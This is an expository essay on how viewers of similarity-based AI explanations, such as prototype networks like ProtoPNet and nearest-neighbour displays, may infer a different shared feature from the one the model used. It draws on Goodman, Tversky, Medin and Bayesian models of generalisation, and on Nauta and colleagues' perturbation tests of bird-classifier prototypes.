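# Why people misread similarity explanations: inferring a different shared feature from the one the model used

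## What a similarity explanation shows and what it leaves out

A similarity explanation accounts for an AI system's output by showing one or more examples that the system treats as similar to the input, or to each other. A program that names birds from photographs might label a picture "white pelican" and put an earlier photograph of a white pelican beside it. The viewer usually has to work out which feature, or property of the input, the two pictures share, such as the colour of the neck, the shape of the beak or the texture of the plumage.

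*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) describes a bird classifier in which one of the stored pictures showed red, webbed feet. The similarity score for this picture depended mainly on the red colour and little on shape, but a person might well conclude that the classifier matched new birds to it by their webbing.

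Here the model's similarity score depends on red (the used feature), but a person might conclude that the examples share webbing (the inferred feature). Nauta and colleagues tested the classifier and only supposed what a person would think. Their case therefore shows that an explanation could mislead people, but only studies of people can show that one did.

### Three forms of similarity explanation

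The evidence concerns three forms of similarity explanation. The simplest is the nearest neighbour, the stored example closest to the input by some measure of distance. As Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues describe it in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), the message is that the model calls an image a cat because similar images in its training data were cats. Software can look up neighbours for almost any trained classifier, even one that doesn't use them to classify. In that case, as *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out, the neighbour search is a stand-in for the model.

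A prototype is a stored example, or part of one, that a model compares with each new input as part of calculating its output. The red feet above are a prototype.

Top-activating examples explain a unit inside a network instead of a single output. A unit is a neuron or a learned direction. Researchers run a large dataset through the network, measure the unit's activity for each input, and display the inputs for which it is most active as evidence of what it detects. The viewer looks for what these inputs have in common.

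### Embeddings and distance

Finding neighbours or prototypes requires a measure of how far apart two inputs are. A network receives a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph as about 150,000 numbers. Comparing two photographs pixel by pixel works badly because most of these numbers change when a bird sits slightly further to the left.

The network therefore turns each input into a much shorter list of numbers, its embedding. Training adjusts the network so that inputs with the same label tend to end up with similar lists. Distance in this space stands for dissimilarity. The usual calculation subtracts one list from the other, squares each difference and adds up the results:

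d = (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²

Each number in the list usually reflects a mixture of properties. Nobody assigns the first number to colour or the second to shape, so the positions have no names.

Which example is "most similar" depends on the list searched and the measure used. Hanawa and colleagues compared fourteen measures. Distance between raw inputs doesn't depend on the model, so it would retrieve the same neighbours for a trained network and for one with random settings. With that measure, in about 62 per cent of cases on average, the nearest training example belonged to the class the model had predicted. The figure was 88 per cent with embeddings from the layer just before the output, and over 99 per cent with a measure based on how each example would shift the model's settings during training. A viewer who sees only the selected picture cannot tell which measure was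 used to select it.

These tests check whether an example is a plausible one to show, which is a weaker requirement than making clear which feature the model used. Hanawa and colleagues note that viewers may supply different reasons for the similarity. If a model calls a cat an animal because it resembles a frog, one person may find this acceptable because both have eyes, while another may find it absurd. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* warns that a user who cannot see why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other. A user who infers the wrong reason has less cause to ask for the right one than this user, who at least knows that something is missing.

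### How a prototype network reaches its score

In *This Looks Like That* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which became the template for most later work on prototypes. They trained it on photographs of 200 bird species.

1. A convolutional network, a standard design for images, turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to a patch of the photograph and holds a latent vector, which is an embedding for that patch. In the version that Nauta and colleagues used, each vector has 128 numbers.
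2. The network stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. Each prototype is also a latent vector. During training the software sets it equal to the vector of a patch from a real photograph of that species, so that it can display the prototype as a picture.
3. For each prototype, the network calculates the squared distance to all 49 cells and keeps the smallest. Call this d.
4. It converts d into a similarity score, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a very small positive number that prevents division by zero. A small distance gives a high score, and the score falls towards zero as the distance grows.
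5. It multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds up the results for each species. The species with the highest total is the output.

Chen and colleagues use a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker as an example. The bird's head had a similarity score of 6.499 with a stored image of a woodpecker's head, and its wing scored 4.392 with a stored image of a wing. The display boxes the head in the new photograph and shows the stored head next to it, along with the score. Many viewers will see this as a complete explanation.

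The score, however, does not identify which features made the images similar. The network added up 128 squared differences to get it, and the total does not record which of them were large. A head with only a slightly wrong colour can have the same d as one with only a slightly wrong outline. The box does not show which features mattered either, because it contains colour, outline and texture together.

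Chen and colleagues fairly claim that the examples their design displays take part in the calculation. There is no such assurance when someone searches an ordinary network for the patches that most activate one of its filters and calls those patches prototypes. But their claim covers only which stored patch raised the score, not which feature of the patch did so. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on networks of this family published from 2019 to 2025, and they still list this as an open problem because the matching does not specify whether shape, colour or texture counted. They note that one recent design separates colour from the other features but leaves shape and texture unexplained.

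### One example, two models

An invented case with only two features makes the gap easier to see. Suppose that a model describes each bird by a colour value and a shape value, both between 0 and 1. The query, the bird to be explained, has colour 0.9 and shape 0.9. Three stored birds are available as examples:

- A has colour 0.9 and shape 0.1, so it matches the query in colour only.
- B has colour 0.3 and shape 0.9, so it matches in shape only.
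- C has colour 0.85 and shape 0.85, so it nearly matches in both.

The model multiplies each squared difference by a weight and adds the results. One version weights colour at 0.9 and shape at 0.1. For A, the colours are equal and the shapes differ by 0.8, so the squared distance is 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064. Another version swaps the weights.

| Stored bird | Squared distance, colour weighted 0.9 | Squared distance, shape weighted 0.9 |
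|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.1) | 0.064 | 0.576 |
| B (0.3, 0.9) | 0.324 | 0.036 |
| C (0.85, 0.85) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

C is the nearest neighbour in both versions, at the same distance. With ε set to 0.0001, ProtoPNet's formula (using natural logarithms) would give C a score of 5.95 in both. Presenting C as the explanation is therefore accurate for both models, but it doesn't reveal their weights. A viewer who decides that the model goes by shape will be right about one version and wrong about the other, and can't tell which version they have from the picture or the score.

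The order of A and B does show something about the weights. If w is the weight on colour and 1 − w the weight on shape, the squared distance is 0.64(1 − w) for A and 0.36w for B, so A comes before B only when w is above 0.64. C is the nearest of the three for every w between about 0.007 and 0.996.

Interfaces usually show the closest match, which here is the least informative of the three birds. They would leave out A and B because those are poorer matches. Even if both were on screen, the viewer would learn only whether the weight is above or below 0.64, and would have to notice that A and B differ from the query in different ways. Real embeddings have many more than two dimensions, and their features have no labels.

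### The case for explaining by example

There are still good reasons to use examples. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) make the fullest recent case for them in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, a position paper on tabular data such as loan files and patient records. Most of the argument, though, is about people and applies more widely.

Prototype explanations start from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's account of categories, in which people classify an object by comparing it with a representative example they have in mind. Doctors do something similar when they compare a patient with a typical presentation of a disease. People can use a prototype without the translation that an explanation built from boundaries or numerical weights requires.

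People can recognise a familiar pattern faster than they can weigh dozens of separate numbers, which soon exceed what working memory can hold. Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that people who face such a list tend to give up on analysis and accept whatever the system outputs. A prototype that groups a few related values into one recognisable unit avoids this. It should also prompt a closer look if it clashes with the viewer's own idea of the category.

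Ordinary users seem to like examples. *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) asked 455 people to choose between pairs of explanations for the same output. When one of the pair was an explanation by example, participants preferred it in 89.6 per cent of comparisons for images, 70.9 per cent for audio and 84.8 per cent for heart recordings. For text, however, they preferred a method that highlights words. Participants were asked which explanation was better, and a person can prefer an explanation and still misread it.

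Karolczak and Stefanowski report no new experiments, and they acknowledge that the cognitive benefits remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings. The alarm they describe also depends on the viewer seeing a mismatch. Webbed feet are a sensible way to recognise a water bird, so a viewer who thought the red-footed prototype was about webbing would see nothing wrong.

Karolczak and Stefanowski's own illustrations avoid this difficulty because they name the features. One hypothetical prototype for a luxury property specifies an area of at least 250 square metres, a distance of no more than 2 kilometres from the centre and a construction date of 2020 or later, which leaves the reader little to guess. An image patch comes with no such description, and Karolczak and Stefanowski say that no network can yet find such groupings of features in tabular data by itself across different domains.

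Examples may appeal to people partly because viewers supply some of the explanation themselves. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, interviewed 32 people without technical knowledge of AI and showed them mock-up explanations on cards. Participants understood similar examples at once. The cards gave little information about how the AI reached its decision, and participants made up a process by comparing the examples. There was no working model, so the interviews cannot show whether those accounts would have been right. They do suggest that people may fill in the missing step without noticing.

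Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), who favour explanations by example, describe them in *Comparables XAI* as accessible but imprecise, particularly for predictions such as house prices, where the examples differ from the case at hand in many features at once.

### Two other errors

Inferring the wrong feature is easy to confuse with misjudging whether the output is right or trusting the system too much. Suppose a volunteer at a nature reserve uses the classifier with the red-footed prototype. It names a bird correctly, and she accepts the name after checking it against a field guide. Her judgement of the output is sound and her trust in it is reasonable, but she wrongly believes the classifier matched the webbing. This error will matter when she tries to predict what the classifier will do with a red-footed bird that has no webbing. Researchers use the term "simulatability" for how well a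 person can predict the model's output from the explanation.

Many user studies measure whether people can tell right outputs from wrong ones. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed people an image with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw the image's three nearest neighbours from the predicted class. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, participants who saw the neighbours averaged 76.08 per cent correct, against 72.44 per cent for those who saw only the confidence score. On dog breeds, the neighbours lowered accuracy from 61.71 to 57.20 per cent. Neither result shows which feature participants thought the classifier had used. A participant could reject a wrong label because the dog in the image had different ears, and still not know which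 feature the classifier had used.

People can come to rely too much on a system whether they infer the right feature, the wrong one or none at all. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey of the field, reports user research in which explanations by example were persuasive and often increased reliance on predictions, including incorrect ones. Jin and colleagues summarise an experiment by Cai and colleagues with 1,150 users of an online drawing game, in which people who received similar examples felt they understood the AI better and rated its capability higher.

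## Theory: why the same examples fit many shared features

The volunteer with the red-footed prototype chose webbing when the classifier had used colour. She could have chosen many other features, since both pictures might also show an adult bird, a wet surface or a leg in the left half of the frame. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people settle on one shared feature when many are available, and their theories suggest where a viewer is likely to choose a different feature from the one the model used.

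### Goodman's argument

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that every pair of things shares exactly the same number of properties. If so, counting shared properties cannot show that two pelicans are more alike than a pelican and a bus. Similarity also cannot mean sharing at least one property, since any two things do, or sharing every property, since no two things do.

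His count treats a property as membership of a class, and any collection of things, however arbitrary, can be a class. In a universe of three things, a and b share two classes, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, and every other pair also shares two. With n things there are 2ⁿ − 1 classes, and any pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them. In a universe of twenty photographs, two pictures of pelicans would share 262,144 properties, the same number as a picture of a pelican and a picture of a bus.

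Almost all of these properties, such as being photograph 3, 8 or 17, are useless. Quine (1969) raised the same problem. Things can be grouped into sets in any combination, so anyone who defines similarity by shared properties must first decide what counts as a property. The philosopher David Lewis answered that only some properties, which he called sparse, make things alike. *Two Conceptions of Similarity* gives the example of a raven and a writing desk. Both belong to the class of ravens and writing desks, but this doesn't make them at all alike. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* treats sparse properties as one of several ways to avoid the absurd result that all pairs are equally alike.

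Lewis's answer rules out the arbitrary classes, but it leaves colour, webbing, posture, size and background, any of which a viewer could reasonably pick. It is also about which properties make things alike, while a network may use any regularity that helped in training.

Goodman considered another fix, weighing properties by their importance, but objected that importance changes with the person and the occasion. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going, so each will group the same bags differently. Goodman also described three glasses, holding water, hydrochloric acid and water with red dye. The plain water and the acid look alike, but a thirsty person would group the plain water with the dyed water.

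He concluded that "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled". Once someone names the shared property, the word "similar" adds nothing. To say that two birds are similar in having red feet is only to say that both have red feet. In a similarity explanation, training has already determined which properties affect the score, but the display doesn't name them, so viewers fill the blank with whatever seems important to them.

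Another of Goodman's examples applies to displays with several neighbours. Of three discs, one is half red and half blue, another is half blue and half yellow, and the last is half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. A nearest-neighbour search compares the input with each stored example separately, so one neighbour may be close because of its colour and another because of its outline. A viewer who looks for one feature shared by the whole row may find one that had little effect on which examples were retrieved, just as someone looking at the discs may notice that all three are round.

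Goodman thought statements of similarity work well enough in ordinary talk, where context makes clear which shared feature the speaker means. A picture placed beside a classifier's output usually lacks that context.

### How comparison fixes a respect

People agree fairly well when they rate how alike things are, and they seldom have trouble with the countless properties that things share. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) argued in *Respects for Similarity* that similarity is flexible but not arbitrary. In their view, comparing two things determines the respects in which a person finds them similar, and it does so in regular ways that experiments can study.

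They describe comparison as a search in which people take a prominent property of one item and check whether the other shares it. Someone comparing England with the United States cannot recall everything they know about both. That person may think of English football, ask whether the same holds for the United States, and remember that its team once played in the World Cup.

To test this, Medin and colleagues showed 24 students pairs of simple drawings and asked them to type the similarities and differences. Many sets included a drawing that people could read in two ways. One such drawing looked like a comb whose last protrusion could be either a prong or part of the base. Some students saw it beside a figure with three clear prongs, and others saw it beside a figure with four.

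The students tended to interpret the ambiguous drawing in a way that matched its partner. On average, 15.75 descriptions per ambiguous set agreed with the partner's version and 4.86 with the rival version. The tendency remained, though weaker, when the researchers counted only the differences that students listed (7.20 against 4.76). A student might write that the last of the four prongs was bent, which assumes that there were four.

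The pattern reversed for drawings that had only one reading. Students mentioned features that distinguished a drawing from its partner about three times as often as features the two shared. Carrying a feature from one picture to the other therefore seems to depend on ambiguity. Prototype displays may often be ambiguous, because a small crop from a photograph can be hard to make out. A viewer who sees clear webbing in the stored patch may see webbing in a blurred foot that has none.

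The experiment was small and used line drawings, so it is weak evidence about how often this would happen with photographs. But it suggests why a viewer may not notice that more than one shared feature was possible. Comparing the pictures affects what the viewer sees in each one before they ask what the pictures share.

Medin and colleagues' reply answers Goodman's objection for human similarity judgments. It helps less with similarity explanations, because training determines which respects count in the network's score, while the viewer's own comparison determines which ones they notice, and nothing in the theory ensures that these are the same.

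The wording of an explanation may make the misreading worse. Medin and colleagues point out that people sometimes say "similar" without saying in what respect, to leave room for shared properties that nobody has identified yet. A viewer who takes "similar" this way will expect the two birds to have a lot in common, even if the score depended almost entirely on the colour of their feet.

### Tversky's contrast model

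The psychologist Amos Tversky, in *Features of Similarity* (1977), gave a formula for how people combine features into a judgement. He represents each object as a set of features, A for object a and B for object b:

S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

A ∩ B contains the features that both objects have, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is to the person judging. The nonnegative weights θ, α and β control how much the common and distinctive features count. Similarity increases with common features and decreases with distinctive ones, so Tversky called this the contrast model.

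In one test, 48 people rated the similarity of every pair among twelve vehicles, from buses to sleds, and another 40 people listed the features of each vehicle. Tversky estimated f from how often people mentioned a feature and how many vehicles shared it. The resulting measures of common and distinctive features correlated with the ratings at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. So the features people use to judge similarity can be measured, at least for familiar objects.

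A person's judgement of similarity, like a network's score, is a total, and you can't work out the weights from the total alone. If two birds share red feet and webbing, someone who gives red a weight of 3 and webbing a weight of 1 reaches the same total as someone who gives red a weight of 1 and webbing a weight of 3.

Under the contrast model, human similarity judgements differ from distances between embeddings in two ways. Distance is the same in both directions, but Tversky found that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Distance also adds up differences and does not count common features separately, so it is closer to the contrast model with θ set to zero. People judging similarity give common features extra weight.

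Tversky showed this with pairs of countries. When asked which pair was more similar, 67 per cent of one group chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When asked which pair was more different, 70 per cent of another group also chose the two Germanies. People attended to shared features when judging similarity and to distinguishing features when judging difference, and the better-known pair had more of both. The heading "similar examples" is therefore likely to direct attention to what the pictures share and away from small differences that may have affected the score.

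*On the similarity of features* argues that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can list them in advance or independently of context. Tversky partly conceded this, writing that people extract a limited list of relevant features from everything they know about an object before they compare it with another. His formula applies only once that list exists, so it does not cover errors made while extracting it, such as when a viewer completely overlooks the feature the model used.

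### The effect of the other items on show

Tversky thought that a feature's prominence depends partly on which objects are being considered together. Every animal in a zoo is real, so "real" doesn't help sort them and nobody thinks of it. If the collection also includes a mermaid and a phoenix, "real" becomes an obvious way to divide it. Tversky called a feature's usefulness for sorting its "diagnostic value."

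Tversky tested the idea with drawings of faces. Two groups of 50 people each saw a neutral face and chose the most similar of three others. Both groups had the same frowning face and the same smiling face to choose from, but the third option differed. When it was a second smiling face, 44 per cent chose the original frowning face and 42 per cent the original smiling one. When it was a second frowning face, 12 per cent chose the original frowning face and 80 per cent the smiling one. Tversky argued that two smiling faces make people sort the faces into smiling and not smiling, which groups the neutral face with the frowning one.

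The result was similar for countries. People were asked which of three countries was most like Austria. When the options were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 60 per cent chose Hungary and 14 per cent chose Sweden. Including Poland drew attention to the countries' political systems at the time, and including Norway drew attention to geography.

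These shifts have another possible cause. Suppose half of all people always think a neutral face is more like a smile than a frown. If the options include two smiling faces, these people will split their votes between them, so each smiling face will get a smaller percentage even though nobody's view of the similarity has changed. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, separated the two explanations by asking people to rank all three options as well as choose one. Vote splitting cannot change whether someone ranks the frown above the original smile.

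Evers and Lakens ran both experiments with Dutch students and with American online workers, using preregistered plans and larger samples than Tversky's. The choices shifted in three of the four studies, by less than Tversky reported. In the rankings the shift largely disappeared, except in the American sample that saw faces, where it was still 17.5 percentage points. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed, with an average effect of 4.75 per cent that fell to 0.41 per cent once the rankings removed vote-splitting. Evers and Lakens suggest that the effect may be spurious, or may occur only when people can see the features directly. A grid of photographs would meet that condition, but the Dutch students who saw the same faces showed no effect.

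Tversky's principle implies that such a grid can draw attention away from the feature the model used, because every example has that feature. Suppose a classifier used red feet, and the grid shows nine photographs of red-footed birds, four with their wings spread and five with them folded. The principle predicts that foot colour will become less prominent, because it doesn't divide the set as wing position does. Adding a few birds with grey feet, marked as poor matches, should make the colour more prominent again.

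Another of Tversky's findings supports the remedy. He asked people to rate the similarity of neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland. Average ratings were higher when the list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent. He inferred that being European adds more to the similarity of two countries when the list also includes countries outside Europe. Evers and Lakens did not test this effect.

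There is only modest evidence overall that surrounding items change which features people weigh. There is also an opposing effect, because a viewer trying to find what nine birds have in common will look for features that all nine share. A stronger reason to include poor matches is that they let a careful viewer rule out features.

### Bayesian generalisation

The viewer of a similarity explanation has to guess which feature a few examples share. That guess determines which other birds they expect the classifier to treat the same way. Psychologists model this with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. In this model, the viewer starts with a list of candidate features and a prior for each one, which is how strongly they believe in it before seeing any examples. They multiply each prior by the probability of seeing these examples if that feature were the right one,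 then rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a pool of photographs contains 200 birds with webbed feet and 100 with red feet, and some birds have both. The viewer considers only these two features and starts with a prior of 0.8 for webbed and 0.2 for red. Every bird shown as an example has feet that are both webbed and red. The two features are therefore confounded, meaning that they always occur together in the examples, so the examples do not distinguish them.

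Suppose the viewer assumes that someone drew each example at random from the birds that have the right feature. If that feature is webbing, the chance of drawing any particular photograph is 1 in 200. If it is red feet, the chance is 1 in 100. Each example is therefore half as probable under webbing as under red. The odds for webbing, meaning the belief in webbing divided by the belief in red, after n examples are:

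odds = (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (1/200 ÷ 1/100)ⁿ = 4 × 0.5ⁿ

The odds in favour of webbing are 2 after one example, 1 after two and 0.5 after three, so belief in webbing falls from 80 per cent to 67, 50 and then 33 per cent. If webbing were what mattered, some of the examples should have been webbed birds with feet of another colour. When two groups both fit the examples, each new example favours the smaller group. Psychologists call this the size principle.

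A viewer who does not assume the examples were drawn at random only checks whether each example has a candidate feature. These examples have both features, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and belief in webbing stays at 80 per cent, whether there are three examples or thirty.

Both viewers could rule out webbing if they saw one red-footed bird without it. That bird could not have come from the webbed group, so its probability under the webbing hypothesis is zero, and belief in that hypothesis falls to zero. In this case, one example that separates the two features is more informative than any number of examples that have both.

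The viewer may also suspect that the classifier wants both features at once. Say that 50 birds in the pool have feet that are red and webbed, and that the priors are 0.7 for webbed, 0.2 for red and 0.1 for both. A viewer who assumes random draws would then revise their beliefs as follows (the figures are rounded):

| Examples seen | Belief in webbed | Belief in red | Belief in both |
|---|---|---|---|
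| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 47% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 23% | 26% | 52% |
| 3 | 8% | 18% | 74% |
| 4 | 2% | 11% | 87% |

If the classifier uses red alone, more examples eventually make this viewer's answer worse. The viewer's belief that it uses red alone rises at first but has fallen to 11 per cent after four examples. By then, the viewer would be 89 per cent sure that the classifier would not match a red-footed bird without webbing.

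These calculations simplify by treating a feature as present or absent, whereas a network's score varies by degree. A search through embeddings could return an unwebbed bird even if webbing raised the score, because a very close match in colour could make up for the missing webbing. With a real network, an unwebbed example would therefore show that webbing is not required, but not whether it has some influence. The calculations also assume a fixed list of candidate features, while Medin and colleagues' comb drawings suggest that the list can change as people compare the pictures.

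### How the viewer thinks the examples were chosen

The two viewers above saw the same photographs and disagreed only because they made different assumptions about where the photographs came from. Neither assumption is correct for a nearest-neighbour search, which returns the closest photographs instead of drawing at random from the birds that have the feature the model used.

The closest photographs often resemble the input in many respects, as bird C did for both versions of the model in the earlier example. When a search would return the same bird under either hypothesis, that bird is not evidence for either over the other, and a viewer who understood this would stay 80 per cent confident in webbing. A viewer who assumed random draws would drop to 33 per cent after three such birds. That shift would be in the right direction only by luck if the classifier used red, and would lead the viewer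 away from a correct belief if it used webbing.

Near-duplicate examples make the problem worse. Three neighbours may be photographs of the same flock taken seconds apart. The formula treats them as three independent draws, although together they provide little more information than one.

People may also suppose that someone picked the examples to help them learn. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) models a teacher choosing examples of a concept for a learner. The teacher favours examples that would raise the learner's belief in the correct concept. The learner, knowing this, infers which concept would have led the teacher to choose those examples. The model fitted the results of three experiments well, using concepts defined by rules, prototypes and causes.

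In the bird example, with webbed and red again the only candidates, the teacher can show one of three kinds of photograph: red and webbed, red only, or webbed only. A teacher who wants to convey "red" compares what the learner would believe after each. A bird with both features would leave the learner's belief in "red" at 0.2, while a bird with red feet and no webbing would raise it to 1. If the teacher chooses in proportion to these numbers, the chance of showing a bird with both features is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17 per cent. For a teacher who wants to convey "webbed", the same calculation gives 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 44 per cent.

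The learner now sees a bird with both features. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.8 × 0.44 for webbed and 0.2 × 0.17 for red, so belief in webbing rises to 91 per cent. It rises because the learner reasons that a teacher who meant "red" would probably have avoided the webbing. Belief in webbing after seeing the same photograph could thus be 67, 80 or 91 per cent, depending only on how the viewer thinks it was selected.

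This inference is sensible when a human teacher chooses the examples, but it goes wrong with a retrieval algorithm, which does not select examples based on what a viewer would conclude from them or leave out clearer ones on purpose. The more a display looks like deliberate teaching, the more confident a viewer may become about a feature that nobody meant to point out.

*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* reports experiments on people who learn from a teacher, which leaves open whether users see a classifier's examples as if a teacher had chosen them. There is some reason to think they might, since Medin and colleagues observe that people expect a statement of similarity to be informative. "Lemons are like bananas" is true, since both are yellow fruit, but it is an odd thing to say. Someone who reads "this is a pelican because it looks like that one" may likewise expect the comparison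 to be informative.

A designer could try to make the assumption true. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, treat explanation by examples as an act of teaching. Their software includes a second network that stands in for the viewer. The probability of selecting a set of examples is proportional to the probability that this stand-in, having seen the set, would give the same label as the classifier:

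P(examples) ∝ P(stand-in gives the classifier's label | image, examples)

This method chooses examples by their expected effect on a learner rather than their closeness to the input, but it aims to teach the label, not the feature. A set of examples could lead the viewer to predict "pelican" correctly while leaving them with the wrong idea of which feature the classifier used. To teach the feature, the software would need to identify it and model what people believe about features.

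### Where the viewer's priors come from

The invented viewer favoured webbing by four to one before seeing any examples. Real viewers also begin with preferences, partly because some features stand out more than others. Tversky lists brightness, size, clarity and familiarity among the things that make a feature prominent regardless of what else is shown.

The shared features people notice also depend on what they know. Medin and colleagues cite Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), who found that novices sorted physics problems by surface features while experts sorted them by underlying principle. They also report that, when told a cloud is like a sponge, a typical five-year-old explains that both are round and fluffy, while a typical adult explains that both hold water and give it back later. An ornithologist and a casual visitor may therefore see different shared features in the same pair of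 birds, and an adult may look for a meaningful connection when the similarity score depends on something superficial.

Viewers also draw on what they would do themselves. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) base the viewer's prior on belief projection, the assumption that the model judges as the viewer would.

Shape is the best-known preference of this kind. Medin and colleagues describe a study by Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) in which young children saw objects that varied in size, shape and texture. In one condition the experimenter pointed to an object and said, "See this wug? Can you find another wug?" In the other, the experimenter asked only for "another one". Children who heard the invented noun were more likely to choose by shape. By the age of three, children seem to have learned that things with the same name tend to have the same shape.

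A classifier's display usually includes a noun, such as "white pelican" next to two photographs, much as the experimenter attached "wug" to an object. If adults respond as the children did, the label itself will raise their prior for shape features such as webbing, relative to colour features such as redness. This would matter most if the classifier relies on colour or texture, as image networks may.

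The comparison with the control condition shows that a noun increases the preference for shape, but not that people prefer shape whenever they compare things. The participants were children extending a new word to solid objects, whereas a viewer of an explanation is usually an adult who already knows the word and wants to know why a machine applied it. The objects differed in size, shape and texture, so the experiment did not directly test shape against colour, which is the choice in the red-footed prototype. For some categories, a feature other than shape is the obvious one. Few people, for example, would explain a match between two ripe tomatoes by their outline alone.

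### What the theories predict

Viewers should make the most mistakes when the examples share both the feature the model used and another feature that viewers already find more plausible. Showing more examples with both features should either leave the mistake in place or lead viewers to believe that the model needs both. An example that has the feature the model used but not the other one should help, whatever viewers assume about how the system selected it. Viewers who think the examples were chosen to teach them should be more confident in their answers than viewers who know that a search produced the examples.

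The theories cannot predict how often real users will be wrong. The prior of 0.8 was invented, and a prior of 0.3 would have made red the most likely feature from the start. An error rate would depend on how often the feature the model used appears together with a rival feature in the displayed examples, what viewers believe before they see the examples, and how they think the system chose them. Researchers can study the overlap between features without viewers, by changing one feature of an image and measuring how much the model's score changes, but they have to ask viewers what they believe.

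## Tests that change one feature and watch the model's score

A perturbation test changes one feature of an input and measures how much the model's score changes. If turning a bird's feet from red to purple sharply lowers the similarity score, the score depended on their colour, whereas a very small change means their colour mattered little.

In 2020 Nauta and colleagues applied such a test to ProtoPNet's prototypes, including the red-footed one.

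### Five changes to a photograph

They chose features that matter to human vision. They took hue, saturation, contrast and shape from research on how people read charts and diagrams, and added texture because neuroscientists have found it important for recognising natural objects. Their software weakens each feature in a different way.

| Feature | Change to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Contrast | Average every pixel with the photograph's mean grey value |
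| Saturation | Average the photograph with a greyscale copy of itself |
| Hue | Shift the hue of every pixel, so that a blue bird turns purple |
| Shape | Displace pixels along a wave in both directions, so that outlines ripple |
| Texture | Apply a denoising filter that blurs fine detail but mostly keeps the outline |

The software then compares the original and the altered photograph with the same prototype. If g is the original similarity score and ĝ the score after the change, the local importance of the feature is the difference:

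local importance = g − ĝ

Both scores are for the same patch, because ProtoPNet might otherwise find a better match elsewhere in the altered photograph, which would hide the effect of the change.

Local importance applies to one photograph. To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average over all the training photographs, but a plain average would understate every feature. Most photographs contain nothing like the prototype, so their scores are low to begin with and barely move. The global importance therefore weights each photograph by its original score:

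global importance = Σ g(g − ĝ) ÷ Σ g

Suppose a prototype shows a beak, and the software tests it on ten photographs. One contains such a beak and scores 5, which drops to 2 when the hue changes. The other nine score 0.5 and don't change. The plain average of the ten differences is 0.3, which looks negligible. Weighting each difference by the photograph's original score gives an average of 15 ÷ 9.5, or about 1.6.

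Nauta and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on 5,994 photographs of the 200 bird species. The trained model named the right species for 78.3 per cent of 5,794 test photographs, slightly below the 80.2 per cent reported in the original ProtoPNet paper.

Comparing a drastic colour change with a slight ripple would make colour look more important than it is. The researchers therefore adjusted the strength of each change until the embeddings of the training photographs moved by the same average distance, 0.0002. People could easily see changes of this size, but the embeddings of the altered photographs stayed close to those of the originals. More extreme changes might have produced pictures unlike anything in the training data, and a network's output can be erratic on such pictures.

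This procedure equalises the network's average response to the changes, but not how large the changes look. If the network had hardly responded to outlines, the procedure would have required a stronger ripple. The scores are therefore better for comparing prototypes than for deciding whether the network as a whole relies more on colour or on shape.

The importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely between prototypes, most of all for hue. Saturation and contrast had a moderate influence throughout. A viewer therefore could not apply one rule, such as "this classifier relies on colour", to every prototype.

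### Red feet, a red eye and a spotted bird

For the red-footed prototype, hue had high global importance and shape had low global importance. As a check, Nauta and colleagues looked at the test photographs of other species that scored highest with the prototype, and these also suggested that it responds to red feet rather than webbed ones.

Another prototype showed a bird's red eye. The researchers expected people to choose colour as the shared feature, to be surprised when a black-eyed bird scored highly, and perhaps to trust the classifier less. But hue had rather low importance, about the same as shape. The photographs that matched best had dark and light stripes around the eye.

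The viewer is expected to give too much weight to shape with the feet prototype and too much to colour with the eye prototype. General advice to pay more attention to colour would therefore help with the feet but make the mistake with the eye worse.

The third case is a greenish patch from a photograph of a Spotted Catbird. ProtoPNet gave it a high similarity score with a differently coloured patch from another species. A person might look for something green in both patches, or see no similarity between them. Texture, contrast and shape were important to the score but hue was not, so Nauta and colleagues attribute the match to the pattern of dots. This case is the least misleading of the three, because the difference in colour may prompt a viewer to ask what the patches share.

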